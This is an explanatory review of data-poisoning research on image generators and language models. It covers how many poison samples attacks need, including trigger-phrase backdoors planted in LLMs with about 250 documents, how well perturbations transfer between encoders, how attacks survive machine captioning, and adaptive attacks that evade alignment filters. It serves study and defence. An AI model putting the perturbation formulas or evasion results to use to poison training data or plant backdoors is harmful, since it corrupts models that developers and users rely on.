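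### Copyright poison in a growing dataset

Wang, Shen and colleagues tested dilution more directly with SilentBadDiffusion, the attack that hides a copyrighted picture in pieces. They kept the poison for each target at an average of 118 images and increased the clean data from 5,000 to 60,000 images. In a second test, they kept 10,000 clean images and removed some of the poison. The table combines both tests and sorts the results by the poison's share of the training data.

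| Poison images | Clean images | Poison share | Outputs that copied the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The attack's success rate closely follows the share of training images that are poisoned and hardly depends on their number. The attack did almost as well with 36 poison images among 10,000 clean ones as with 118 among 30,000.

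The researchers point out that a rate of 1.13% still gives the copyright owner about one usable copy per 100 attempts. However, the rate fell by a factor of four when the clean data doubled from 30,000 to 60,000 images. If it kept falling that fast, four more doublings would bring the clean data to just under a million images, still a tiny dataset for a base model, and the rate to about one copy in 23,000 attempts.

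### Why 250 documents can be enough for a language model

Research on language models, however, suggests that the number of poisoned samples needed may not grow with the size of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

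The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, presents the dependence on the absolute number of poisoned samples as a key finding about data poisoning in general.

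That generalisation probably doesn't extend to a word like "dog". In the simple formula for logos, the chance that a given type of caption produces the attacker's result is $p/(p+c)$, where $p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $c$ the number of clean ones. Nobody else uses the trigger phrase, so $c$ stays at zero however much clean text the dataset contains. For "dog", $c$ grows with every batch of pictures the developer collects.

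Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical account of the trigger case. They analyse a very small classifier that can learn one new feature from its data. If $\pi$ is the poisoned fraction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves an input, the attack's success depends on

$$\pi \alpha^4$$

For a classifier that can't learn new features, the attack's success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$. If the clean data grows so much that the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the attacker needs a trigger 100 times as strong to compensate, compared with ten times as strong for a classifier that can learn new features. An odd string of characters is already very distinctive, so it may be stronger than the attack requires. An attacker who targets "dog" can't make the word more distinctive, because ordinary users and captions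 use it too.

Language models are also harder to poison when there is no trigger and true statements compete with false ones. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), the share of questions on which a model gave the false answer rose steadily with the ratio of poisoned to clean text, but passed 55% only at ratios of 0.9 and 1.0. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which counts against concept sparsity.

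Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing, also without a trigger. They kept the poison at a fixed share of the training text while the models and the amount of text grew about 20-fold. The effect stayed roughly the same, particularly at the higher shares. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, increasing it about 20-fold should have had a larger effect.

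Even with a narrow target, a fixed number of poisoned examples can lose its effect as the clean data grows. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models to answer in German when a prompt involved the name Michael. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62% as the clean data grew to 400,000 examples. With 500, the effect weakened once each batch (the group of examples used for one weight update) contained less than one poisoned example on average. If a developer trained on 600 million pictures in batches of 2,048, 100 poison images would appear in only about one batch in 2,900.

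### What the image experiments add

Evidence from models that match images with text gives mixed support to the constant-number idea. Carlini and colleagues succeeded 60% of the time with 1,000 swapped pictures in LAION-400M. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the success of attacks on a single image rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off after about 35. But these attacks change how CLIP interprets one particular image, which, like a trigger phrase, has few or no clean samples competing with the poison.

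Friedrich and colleagues' study of unsafe images is the best recent scaling experiment for image generators. Its results suggest that the share of unsafe images in the training data matters more than their number. But the captions were accurate, so the study provides little evidence about overwriting a word's meaning. The missing experiment would keep a set of Nightshade samples fixed while increasing the clean data from a million image-caption pairs to a hundred million.

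Breaking a whole model would be much harder than corrupting a word if the damage depends on the share of poisoned images. The SDXL test with 250 poisoned concepts used one poison image for every four clean ones. Matching that ratio for LAION-Aesthetic would take 150 million poison images. Language-model results also suggest that general damage depends on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text rose approximately as a power of that share.

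### Which concepts remain exposed

The easiest targets in a large dataset are names and styles with few images. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted the training images for hundreds of artists, celebrities and politicians, and compared those images with the output of Stable Diffusion versions trained on LAION's billions of image-caption pairs. The models began to imitate a face or an art style recognisably at about 200 to 600 training images.

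A generator can therefore learn what a name means from a few hundred pictures among billions, if few other pictures give the name a different meaning. The threshold is an estimate because the researchers compared different people and styles within finished models instead of training new models with more or fewer pictures of each. They also assumed that every picture of a concept contributes equally, while Nightshade depends on some pictures contributing far more than others.

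An illustrator with 600 pictures in the data would need only 12 poison images under the 2% rule, though the small-scale tests suggest that 50 to 100 is more realistic. One artist might be able to supply that many. Van Gogh has about 213,000 images in the data, so the rule gives about 4,300. Caption counts can overstate the number of poison images needed, because Verma and colleagues found that only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or style actually contained it.

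A poisoner can also avoid competing with large numbers of clean pictures by attacking a phrase that is rare in captions, like the "4K, high quality" trigger in *Silent Branding Attack*. A new character, product or style may be vulnerable until enough clean pictures of it appear online. Common words such as "portrait" are much safer in a full training run, but they lose most of that protection when a developer updates a model on only 100,000 new pictures.

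## Whether poison made on one model works on another

Estimates of how much poison an attack needs assume that each poison image has its full effect on the model being trained. Clean-label poison may have less effect, because artists usually don't know which encoder a company will use, and the model may not exist yet when they post their images. They have to compute the poison on a surrogate, such as an open version of Stable Diffusion, and hope that it also works on the company's model.

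### What has to carry over

A small change $\delta$ to a picture's pixels changes an encoder's output by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output number responds to each pixel value. For the attacker's encoder $A$ and the victim's encoder $B$,

$$\mathcal{E}_A(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{E}_A(x) + J_A\,\delta, \qquad \mathcal{E}_B(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{E}_B(x) + J_B\,\delta$$

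The attacker chooses $\delta$ so that $J_A\,\delta$ moves encoder $A$'s representation of a dog picture towards its representation of cats. This calculation does not control $J_B\,\delta$, the corresponding change in encoder $B$. If $B$ responds to the same fine patterns, its representation of the picture also moves towards cats. If it doesn't, the developer is in effect training on an ordinary dog picture with a correct caption, which slightly strengthens the model's association between dogs and the word the attacker wanted to corrupt.

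The picture can also move in $B$'s feature space without getting closer to the cats. This might be enough for a tool like Glaze or Mist, since almost any damage to an imitator's model helps the artist. Nightshade depends on many samples pushing in the same direction, so unrelated shifts would probably be much weaker. *CAT* (2025) compared nine protection methods and found that all distorted a picture's encoding more than random noise of the same size. An encoder that doesn't respond to the pattern may treat it much like that noise.

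### Nightshade's cross-model test

Shan and colleagues made poison on each of their four models and used it to attack all four, with 200 poison samples per attack. The table gives the attack success rate measured by CLIP.

| Poison computed on | Latent diffusion, trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion, trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
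| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The average success rate was 91% when the attacker and the trainer used the same model and 83% when they didn't. Poison made on SDXL transferred best, with 85–90% success on the other three models. The researchers suggest this is because SDXL, the best-performing model, extracts more general features.

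The eight-point drop may understate the effect of transfer, because 200 samples is a large dose for this attack. Poison computed on SDXL itself reached a success rate of 85% with 100 samples, while poison from the other three models reached only 72–80% on SDXL with 200. With matched models, Nightshade achieved about 70–80% with 50 samples. Transfer may therefore have reduced the poison's strength by between half and three quarters, even among these models.

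These rates show only how often the models failed to draw the requested concept, not how often they drew the destination concept.

### How different the four models were

Stable Diffusion 2 has the same encoder as the 1.x versions, and SDXL's encoder has the same design with retrained weights, according to Ding and colleagues. The model trained from scratch followed the original latent diffusion recipe, so its encoder is probably similar too.

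The training data varied more. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd were trained on LAION, SDXL on a private collection, and the from-scratch model on Conceptual Captions. But those datasets trained the drawing networks, and the perturbation acts on the encoder, so varying the data while keeping a similar encoder is a fairly easy test of transfer.

DeepFloyd should have been the hard test because it has no VAE and works directly on pixels, first generating a 64-by-64 picture and then enlarging it with further networks. Shrinking a 512-by-512 picture to that size averages each 8-by-8 block of pixels into one, which should remove much of a fine perturbation and leave a small picture of a dog with a caption about a dog.

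But poison computed on SDXL succeeded 90% of the time on DeepFloyd, which works on pixels, as often as poison computed on DeepFloyd itself. Shan and colleagues say only that DeepFloyd has a different architecture. They don't explain what they used as its feature extractor or why the poison would work on pixels. If the result holds up, Nightshade must work partly by some means other than fooling a VAE. Repeating the test on another pixel model, with randomly perturbed dog pictures as a control, would help settle this.

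### A more pessimistic view from the same group

In 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote that clean-label poison computed for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models". They also said such attacks require full access to the diffusion model, whereas the Nightshade paper assumed only that the attacker had some open model to compute on. Four of the 2025 paper's six authors had worked on Nightshade.

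No measurement supports the statement, and it helps motivate their own attack, which targets captioning models and doesn't depend on the generator's encoder. It is therefore weaker evidence than the table. It may still be the better guide to current generators, because the table mostly covers closely related models and a large dose of poison. Both claims would be roughly right if poison transferred well within a family of encoders and poorly outside it. The DeepFloyd result is the main evidence against this explanation.

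### How encoders have changed

From the first Stable Diffusion to SDXL, the encoder stored four numbers, or channels, for each cell of the grid. A 512 by 512 pixel picture became $64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384$ numbers, one for every 48 colour values in the original. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use 16 channels, which gives 65,536 numbers for the same picture, or one for every 12 colour values.

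The wider encoding keeps more fine detail, such as small text and faces, which could help or hurt a poisoner. An encoder that represents the visible dog more accurately may make it harder to hide a cat in the encoding, but it may also preserve more of the perturbation. Either way, developers trained these encoders separately from Stable Diffusion's, so there is less reason to expect them to respond to the same patterns.

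Other designs differ more. Nvidia's SANA shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 32 instead of 8, and Qwen-Image uses an encoder developed for video. Some research models replace the VAE with a vision network such as DINOv2, which was designed to recognise what a picture contains, not to rebuild its pixels. Multimodal models such as GPT-4o use the same network for text and picture generation. Their developers often don't publish how they encode pictures, so an artist can't compute a perturbation directly on those encoders.

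### Nightshade on a modified encoder

Nobody appears to have published a test of Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or a later generator. In the closest available test, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*) retrained the standard Stable Diffusion encoder to give nearly the same output for a perturbed picture as for the original.

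The encoder was trained on 100,000 pictures for 5,000 steps. Each step involved searching for perturbations that spoiled the reconstructed picture, then adjusting the encoder to resist them. A penalty kept the encoder's output for ordinary pictures close to what it had been before, so existing image-generating networks could still use the encoder.

The team then fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 LAION pictures and added Nightshade samples. The attack worked with the standard encoder even when poison made up a small share of the data, but its success rate stayed low with the hardened encoder, including when the perturbations were clearly visible. In one example, the model with the hardened encoder still drew a cake after poisoning meant to make it draw a car for the prompt "cake".

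Other tools also lost much of their effect. The team edited protected and unprotected pictures and compared the results by FID, where a higher score means the protection changed the edit more.

| Protection | Standard encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221 | 68 |
| Mist | 146 | 61 |
| Glaze | 86 | 57 |

This is a deliberate defence, so the results can't be used to predict what happens with an encoder that is merely different, but they do show that a modest change to the encoder can defeat Nightshade in fine-tuning. The defence would also take a developer little extra work, because it is done once instead of for every picture in the dataset. An artist could try to compute stronger poison against the hardened encoder, but would first have to know that the developer was using it.

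### Similar tools on newer models

More evidence is available on tools that protect pictures from imitation and editing. *VOID* (2026), which introduces a protection method of the same name, includes Nightshade in its main comparison of defences against fine-tuning and related kinds of imitation. Nightshade's perturbation changed the output about as much as those of Glaze and Mist. The FID was 141 for Nightshade, 139 for Glaze, 143 for Mist and 22 for random noise. Results for the other tools are therefore a reasonable guide to how Nightshade's perturbation behaves, but not to its effect on a base model.

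The researchers computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then tried some of them on newer models. In this test they compared VOID with two earlier methods, Smooth and ACE, but left out Nightshade, Glaze and Mist. The table shows how much each method changed the edited pictures, again measured by FID.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1 Kontext | FLUX.2 Klein |
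|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 121 | 108 | 28 | 20 |
| VOID | 299 | 301 | 105 | 87 |
| ACE | – | – | 12 | 7 |
| Random noise | – | – | 8 | 11 |

Smooth lost little of its effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same encoder as 1.5, but lost most of it on both FLUX models. ACE did about as well as random noise on the FLUX models. These models edit pictures by a different procedure, so the encoder may not explain the whole drop. VOID transferred better, probably because it tries to make the encoding as uncertain as possible instead of moving it to a chosen place. A poisoner can't easily copy that approach, because Nightshade works by moving the encoding of a dog picture close to those of cat pictures.

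*BlurGuard* (2025) offers more favourable evidence on transfer. It tests perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and compares them with perturbations computed directly on the newer models. All scores are FIDs for edited pictures, measured after an attacker tried seven cleaning methods on each picture and kept the result that most weakened the protection.

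| Protection | SD 3.5, computed on SD 1.4 | SD 3.5, computed on SD 3.5 | FLUX, computed on SD 1.4 | FLUX, computed on FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 120 | 119 | 64 | 84 |
| PhotoGuard | 113 | 122 | 73 | 80 |
| AdvDM | 98 | 116 | 72 | 83 |
| SDS | 102 | 119 | 59 | 82 |

By these figures, Mist lost nothing on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and about a quarter of its score on FLUX. But the comparison has no score for unprotected pictures that went through the same cleaning. Cleaning also changes a picture, so it may account for a large part of each score. The allowed change to each colour value was also twice as large as in the VOID tests. VOID's results are easier to interpret because they include scores for random noise, and they suggest that most of these perturbations transfer poorly to FLUX.

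Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, reach the same conclusion for six tools, including Mist, PhotoGuard and AdvDM. They point out that a generator with a different design can rebuild a picture and permanently remove the perturbation, whereas an attack that fails to transfer between classifiers leaves the altered picture unchanged. In 2,100 editing tasks, they cleaned protected pictures using such a generator and a little added noise, then edited them with another model. This lowered the FID by 50–70%. An edited and reposted picture may therefore no longer poison even the model the artist targeted.

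None of these papers trained a base model on transferred poison. Their results make it doubtful that 100 samples computed on SDXL would corrupt a word in FLUX, but they can't rule out that 1,000 would.

### Why CLIP is hard to fool by accident

Nightshade's perturbation affects CLIP much less than it affects image generators, which helps the poison get past alignment filters. At a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of clean pairs, Shan and colleagues' alignment filter caught 89% of dirty-label poison but only 47% of Nightshade samples. Rejecting pairs at random at the same rate would have caught 10%, so the perturbation did have a weak effect on CLIP.

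The researchers attribute this to the different tasks the two networks learned. A generator's encoder has to keep the fine detail needed to rebuild a picture, and the perturbation is mostly fine detail. CLIP has to match the picture with a description and relies more on its general content.

If this is correct, poison computed on a VAE should also transfer poorly to generators whose encoders come from recognition networks, since those networks are more like CLIP than like a VAE. An artist could compute the perturbation on such a network instead, but a perturbation that made it encode a dog as a cat might well do the same to CLIP, which would lower the alignment score and make the filter more likely to remove the picture. Shan and colleagues note that defenders could build an alignment filter that responds to the same features as the generator.

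### Computing poison on several encoders at once

The obvious way to improve transfer is to search for one perturbation that works on several encoders. With $K$ encoders, Nightshade's first term would become a sum:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert F_k(x+\delta) - F_k(x_a) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\, 0\right)$$

A pattern that fools several encoders may exploit something they have in common, and so fool others too. How much larger the perturbation must be depends on how much the encoders share. If each of $K$ encoders responds to a completely separate pattern, a perturbation of fixed size has to be divided among the patterns, and each gets only $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the full strength. With four encoders that is half, so restoring full strength would take a perturbation twice as large, and Nightshade's marks are already visible on flat colours. Computing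 time would also grow, from about a minute and a half per picture to roughly six minutes for four encoders of similar speed.

In VOID's tests, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 together as surrogates improved transfer without a larger perturbation. For one kind of editing, the average FID on two other models rose to 363, from 307 and 300 with each surrogate alone. Doubling the allowed change to each colour value raised it to 430, but larger changes also made the pictures look worse. The two surrogates share an encoder, so the gain from combining them must come mainly from using two drawing networks. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the perturbation would work on a model with an unfamiliar encoder.

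*RAPID* (2026) tests different encoder families more directly, though its method is meant to make it harder for rivals to train on pictures from a company's image generator. The method alters the generator's decoder. Protection computed on one encoder transferred poorly to a distant family, but training against several encoders improved the transfer. This suits a company that controls how its pictures are generated. An artist would have to fit all the changes into a finished picture, and the set of encoders would still have to include one similar to the victim's.

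### Poison with visible content

Poison doesn't depend on a particular encoder if its content is visible to a person. Any encoder good enough for a generator will represent the cat in a dirty-label sample as a cat. The poison images in SilentBadDiffusion visibly contain pieces of a copyrighted work, and the KAIST team's visible logos also worked on FLUX without being computed for it.

Wu and colleagues' attack has the same advantage. They perturb a picture of sunflowers, for example, so that a captioning model describes it as a cow. The generator then trains on a picture that still looks like sunflowers but is captioned as a cow. The attack succeeded 94–99% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, which span two generations of encoders.

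Each of these methods lacks an advantage that Nightshade offers artists. An illustrator who wants to post a picture of a dog can't post a cat picture instead, and a mismatched caption is easy to filter out or overwrite. Wu and colleagues' perturbation must fool a captioning model that the attacker may not have access to, though they report some success against commercial captioning models.

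## What happens to poison when a machine writes the captions

An attacker who posts a picture usually no longer chooses the caption the generator learns from. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators and found that, for every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the developers had used a vision-language model to write captions. *Visual Generation in the New Era* also describes re-captioning as standard in the industry. Alt text is short and noisy, and it rarely mentions the details a generator has to learn, such as where objects are or the picture's style.

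The technical reports of 2025 and 2026 also describe training on machine-written captions, but some web text remains. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the developers kept some web captions, partly because their captioner couldn't identify every cartoon character, and combined others with machine-written text. *Z-Image* (2025) describes training on the original text with "a small probability". Its captioner also receives that text, which helps it name people and landmarks correctly. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions", which add background information that may not be visible in the picture.

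### When the false caption disappears

Re-captioning is most effective against dirty-label poison. If an attacker posts a picture of a cat with the caption "a dog running in snow", the captioner replaces that caption with one describing a cat, and the pair becomes an ordinary training example.

The poison keeps some effect where developers still use web captions. Suppose training uses the original caption a fraction $r$ of the time, and an alignment filter removes a fraction $d$ of the mismatched pairs. An attack with $P$ samples then has roughly the strength of

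$$P \cdot r \cdot (1-d)$$

samples. With $r = 0.2$, the figure for MOSS-Image, 500 dirty-label samples count as about 100. If the developer also runs a filter as good as the one Shan and colleagues tested, which caught 89% of such pairs, they count as about 11.

False names may survive machine captioning better than false objects. A captioner can tell a cat from a dog, but it may not recognise the work of a little-known illustrator. If it relies on the accompanying text for the name, someone could post unrelated pictures under that illustrator's name and the captioner might repeat it. Z-Image's developers include this text to reduce mistakes, and it probably does when the text is accurate. But names with few pictures also take the least poison to corrupt, so it would be worth testing the captioner with deliberately false text.

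### Nightshade with new captions

A Nightshade picture that looks like a dog but is encoded like a cat still works as poison if the captioner calls it a dog. If the captioner calls it a cat, the caption matches the encoding and the sample is harmless.

Shan and colleagues tested the effect of machine-written captions using BLIP, a 2022 captioning model. They made 300 poison samples for each concept, replaced every caption in the dataset with one from BLIP, and trained on the result. BLIP often named the poisoned concept or something related to it, and the attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points for both SDXL and the model trained from scratch. They explain that most captioners build on alignment models like CLIP, which the perturbation barely affects.

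The small drop may understate how much the poison weakened, because 300 samples is a large dose. On SDXL, the success rate was already 85% with 100 samples and rose only to 97% with 300, so a fall to 91% would be consistent with the poison losing about half its strength. The success rate might fall much more for an attacker with only 100 samples.

Today's captioners are probably at least as good as BLIP at recognising a dog, which helps the poison work, but their longer captions may weaken it. Nightshade uses captions focused on the word "dog", and BLIP's short sentences are fairly similar. The captions in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) range from about 30 to 1,000 words. A long caption might also mention a leash, a sofa and the light from a window, so the model could associate part of the false encoding with those words.

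Short captions are still used, however. Short and medium captions make up 90% of those in GPIC, the open dataset from Chandrasegaran and colleagues, and Z-Image's captioner also writes tags and imitations of brief user prompts. The main BLIP result, that re-captioning doesn't neutralise Nightshade, therefore probably still holds, but the 6-point figure is much less likely to carry over.

A captioner could in principle undo the attack if it used the same image encoder as the generator. HunyuanImage 3.0 reads input pictures through both a VAE and a separate vision network. A captioner built this way might describe a Nightshade picture as a cat, or as something odd, depending on how much weight it gave to the VAE.

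### Logos and pieces of copyrighted pictures

*Silent Branding Attack* relies on captions that never mention the logo. Re-captioning the images with a model that names the logo should therefore make it rarer in images from ordinary prompts, though this is a prediction based on how the attack works, not a measured result.

Suppose a quarter of the training pictures contain the logo and the captioner mentions it in a fraction $q$ of them. Among pictures whose captions don't mention a logo, the share that contain one is

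$$\frac{0.25\,(1-q)}{0.25\,(1-q) + 0.75}$$

This is 25% if the captioner mentions none of the logos ($q = 0$), 14% if it mentions half of them, and 3% if it mentions 90%.

Current pipelines encourage captions that mention logos. Z-Image's developers instruct their captioner to describe any visible text or watermark. HunyuanImage's captions have a field for named brands, and its developers also run a logo detector and filter out pictures before captioning. Famous brands are the easiest for a captioner to name. In the Pepsi experiment described earlier, the researchers changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions, and a modern captioner might well restore the brand name. An invented symbol on a backpack is harder to identify as a logo, since the captioner may treat it as part of the design. Brief captions would also omit many logos that detailed ones mention.

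SilentBadDiffusion, the attack that hides a copyrighted picture in pieces, depends on repeating the same phrase for the same piece. That link should weaken if the attacker always writes "finned ears" but the captioner writes "blue fins on its head" for one picture and "pointed, webbed ears" for another. But the attacker, who owns the copyright, could run the poison pictures through an open captioner and build the final prompt from the words it uses most often. Detailed captions might help the attack, because they train the generator to combine many described parts in one picture. Re-captioning probably makes the attack less predictable without stopping it. The disguises that Lu and colleagues made, which hide a whole work in a picture's encoding, need no particular phrase and should survive re-captioning much as Nightshade does.

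### Making the captioner write the false caption

Wu and colleagues used the captioner itself to poison the data. When the captioner describes a perturbed picture of sunflowers as a cow, the developer's own pipeline creates the mismatched pair, so the attacker doesn't have to write a false caption.

To compute the perturbation $\delta$, the attacker takes the sunflower picture $x$ and a real picture of a cow $x_t$ and solves

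$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, \phi(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \epsilon$$

where $\phi$ is the part of the captioner that extracts features from pictures. Nightshade's search is similar, but it targets the generator's encoder instead of the captioner. If an artist used both methods on one picture of a dog with "cat" as the false result each time, they would probably cancel out, since the caption and the encoding would agree on a cat.

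The team attacked three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. An attack counted as successful if the caption named the false object, left out the real one, and was closer to the cow picture than to the original. On average, 91% of attacks succeeded on a collection of high-resolution photographs and 72% on LAION-Aesthetic, whose pictures often have plain backgrounds with less detail to hide a perturbation in. Asking CogVLM for the most detailed caption possible made almost no difference.

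The researchers then fine-tuned generators on the mislabelled pictures, using 125 poison samples for each of 25 concepts. The table gives the attack success rate as measured by CLIP. The rate for a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 was about 9%.

| Generator | Mislabelled by the captioner | Ordinary dirty-label poison |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

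The poison also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with fewer samples, succeeding 58% of the time with 25 poison samples per concept, 82% with 50 and 89% with 100. On a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the team trained from scratch on about 500,000 image-text pairs, it succeeded 97% of the time with 500 samples per concept.

Wu and colleagues suggest that perturbed pictures are stronger than plain mislabelled ones because they produce a larger training error. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 support this, but those for SDXL show almost no difference, and those for FLUX slightly favour the plain version.

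The training conditions were very favourable to the attacker. Each fine-tuning set had 12,500 pairs, so the 3,125 poison samples made up a quarter of it. At the batch sizes the team used, 5,000 training steps amount to about 102 passes through the data for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 51 for SDXL and 26 for FLUX. The experiments show convincingly that the method produces effective mismatched pairs, but not that 125 such pairs would corrupt a word in a base model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

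The method could also help attackers who buy expired domains, since controlling the picture at an old link would let them influence its caption too.

### Captioners the attacker can't inspect

A perturbation computed on one captioner fooled the others less than 1% of the time. A perturbation computed against eight open image encoders at once fooled LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81%, but CogVLM only 19%, probably because CogVLM's encoder differed more from those eight.

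The team also tried two commercial services, and Microsoft's mislabelled 42% of the pictures while Google's mislabelled 45%. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the mislabelled pictures. The resulting models failed to draw the requested concept 82% of the time with Microsoft's labels and 73% with Google's. Without this selection, an attacker who wanted 125 mislabelled samples would need to put roughly 300 poisoned pictures in the training set.

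Attackers can check their pictures in advance by submitting them to a public service. After the team reported the problem, Microsoft judged that it had no security impact.

Developers who caption whole datasets may have little reason to use these services. At the prices Wu and colleagues give, $0.60 and $1.50 per 1,000 captions, captioning 100 million pictures would cost $60,000 to $150,000. Chandrasegaran and colleagues captioned that many with an open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in about 1,500 GPU-hours, which would cost $3,000 at the rate of $2 an hour used in *Z-Image*. The lower cost favours open captioners, which an attacker can download and study. But Z-Image's developers trained their own captioner, and an attacker would have to rely on transfer to fool it.

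### Defences and what they cost

A developer can caption a processed copy of each picture and then pair the caption with the original. Only the captioner uses the degraded copy, so the generator loses no image quality directly. Wu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this that take little compute, first against the basic attack and then against an adaptive one whose designer knew about the defences.

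| Processing before captioning | Mislabelled, basic attack | Mislabelled, adaptive attack | Generator failures, basic attack | Generator failures, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Compression stopped the basic attack completely. The adaptive version accounted for compression when computing the perturbation, which also helped it withstand blurring and noise.

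Filtering followed the same pattern. At a setting that wrongly discarded 5% of clean pairs, a filter for image quality removed 6% of the poison, one for caption quality removed 1%, and one for high training error removed 45%. An alignment filter, which checks how well the picture and caption match, removed all of it. The adaptive attack raised the CLIP score between the picture and its false caption, and the alignment filter then removed only 6%. The version designed to fool unfamiliar captioners lost only 13% of its samples to this filter, even though it wasn't built to evade it.

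These adaptive results apply to an attacker who knows the developer's methods and settings, but an artist who posts a picture years before training starts does not know them. The tests also used the four pairs of concepts that were easiest to attack, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

Purification with a diffusion model reduced mislabelling by the adaptive attack to 1.7%, but it also made the captions of clean pictures worse. Their average CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and a developer applying the usual cut-off of 0.2 would discard more than a quarter of the dataset. A generator trained on captions of purified pictures sometimes left out objects or mixed them together. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one Titan RTX GPU, or about 45 seconds each.

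That drawback is probably smaller now. The team used a purifier designed for ImageNet pictures, while the image models that Pleimling and colleagues tested in 2026 can redraw a picture with much less damage. The cleaned copy also doesn't have to be used to train the generator. If it is used only for captioning, it could lose fine detail without making the caption much worse, because a captioner only needs to recognise the contents.

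### Attacks on captioners in 2026

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes an attack that uses one pattern to make BLIP give a chosen description of almost any picture, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a separate perturbation for each. Parekh computed the patterns on about 20 photographs and tested each on 50 new ones. Changing seven small squares, about 1.2% of the picture, produced the chosen word 94–96% of the time on average. For ordinary words such as "pillow" and "cake", the average was 84% with five squares and 52% with three.

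A reusable pattern would save a poisoner a lot of computing time. But the method doesn't limit how strongly it changes the pixels inside each square, so the squares can look like patches of noise. A version that scattered its changes needed to alter 20–35% of the pixels. A curator could also search for the same pattern if it appeared in hundreds of pictures.

Parekh had full access to BLIP, tested no other captioner and trained no image generator. The work is good evidence that an older captioner has this weakness, but weak evidence that Qwen3-VL or the private captioners that large developers use share it.

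Captioners also make mistakes without any attack. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026), a technical report from Adobe, describes invented details and confused relationships between objects as a major obstacle to training good generators. These errors vary from picture to picture, so they probably do less harm than poison to what a generator learns about any one word. But they make poison harder to notice, because a developer who finds sunflowers captioned as a cow could take it for an ordinary mistake.

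### Asking a second model

Since perturbations often fail on a different captioner, a developer could caption each picture with two models and discard it when the captions name different main objects. This should work very well against the basic attack, whose transfer rate is under 1%. If CogVLM were the second captioner, at most 19% of the stronger attack's poison would get through, however often the attack succeeded on the first captioner. An attacker would then need at least 650 pictures in the dataset to get 125 mislabelled samples.

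The attack's success depends on how the developer uses the second caption. Wu and colleagues imitated the method behind Nvidia's SANA generator, in which several captioners each propose a caption and CLIP scores influence which one the developer uses. When the highest-scoring caption always won, the adaptive attack got its false caption chosen 99% of the time, because the attack had raised that score. When the choice was more random, the rate fell to 38%, but the generator still failed 60% of the time. The 38% rate is close to the one in three expected if the perturbation fooled only one of the three captioners. If so, discarding images whose captions disagreed would have caught nearly all of the poison, though the team didn't test this.

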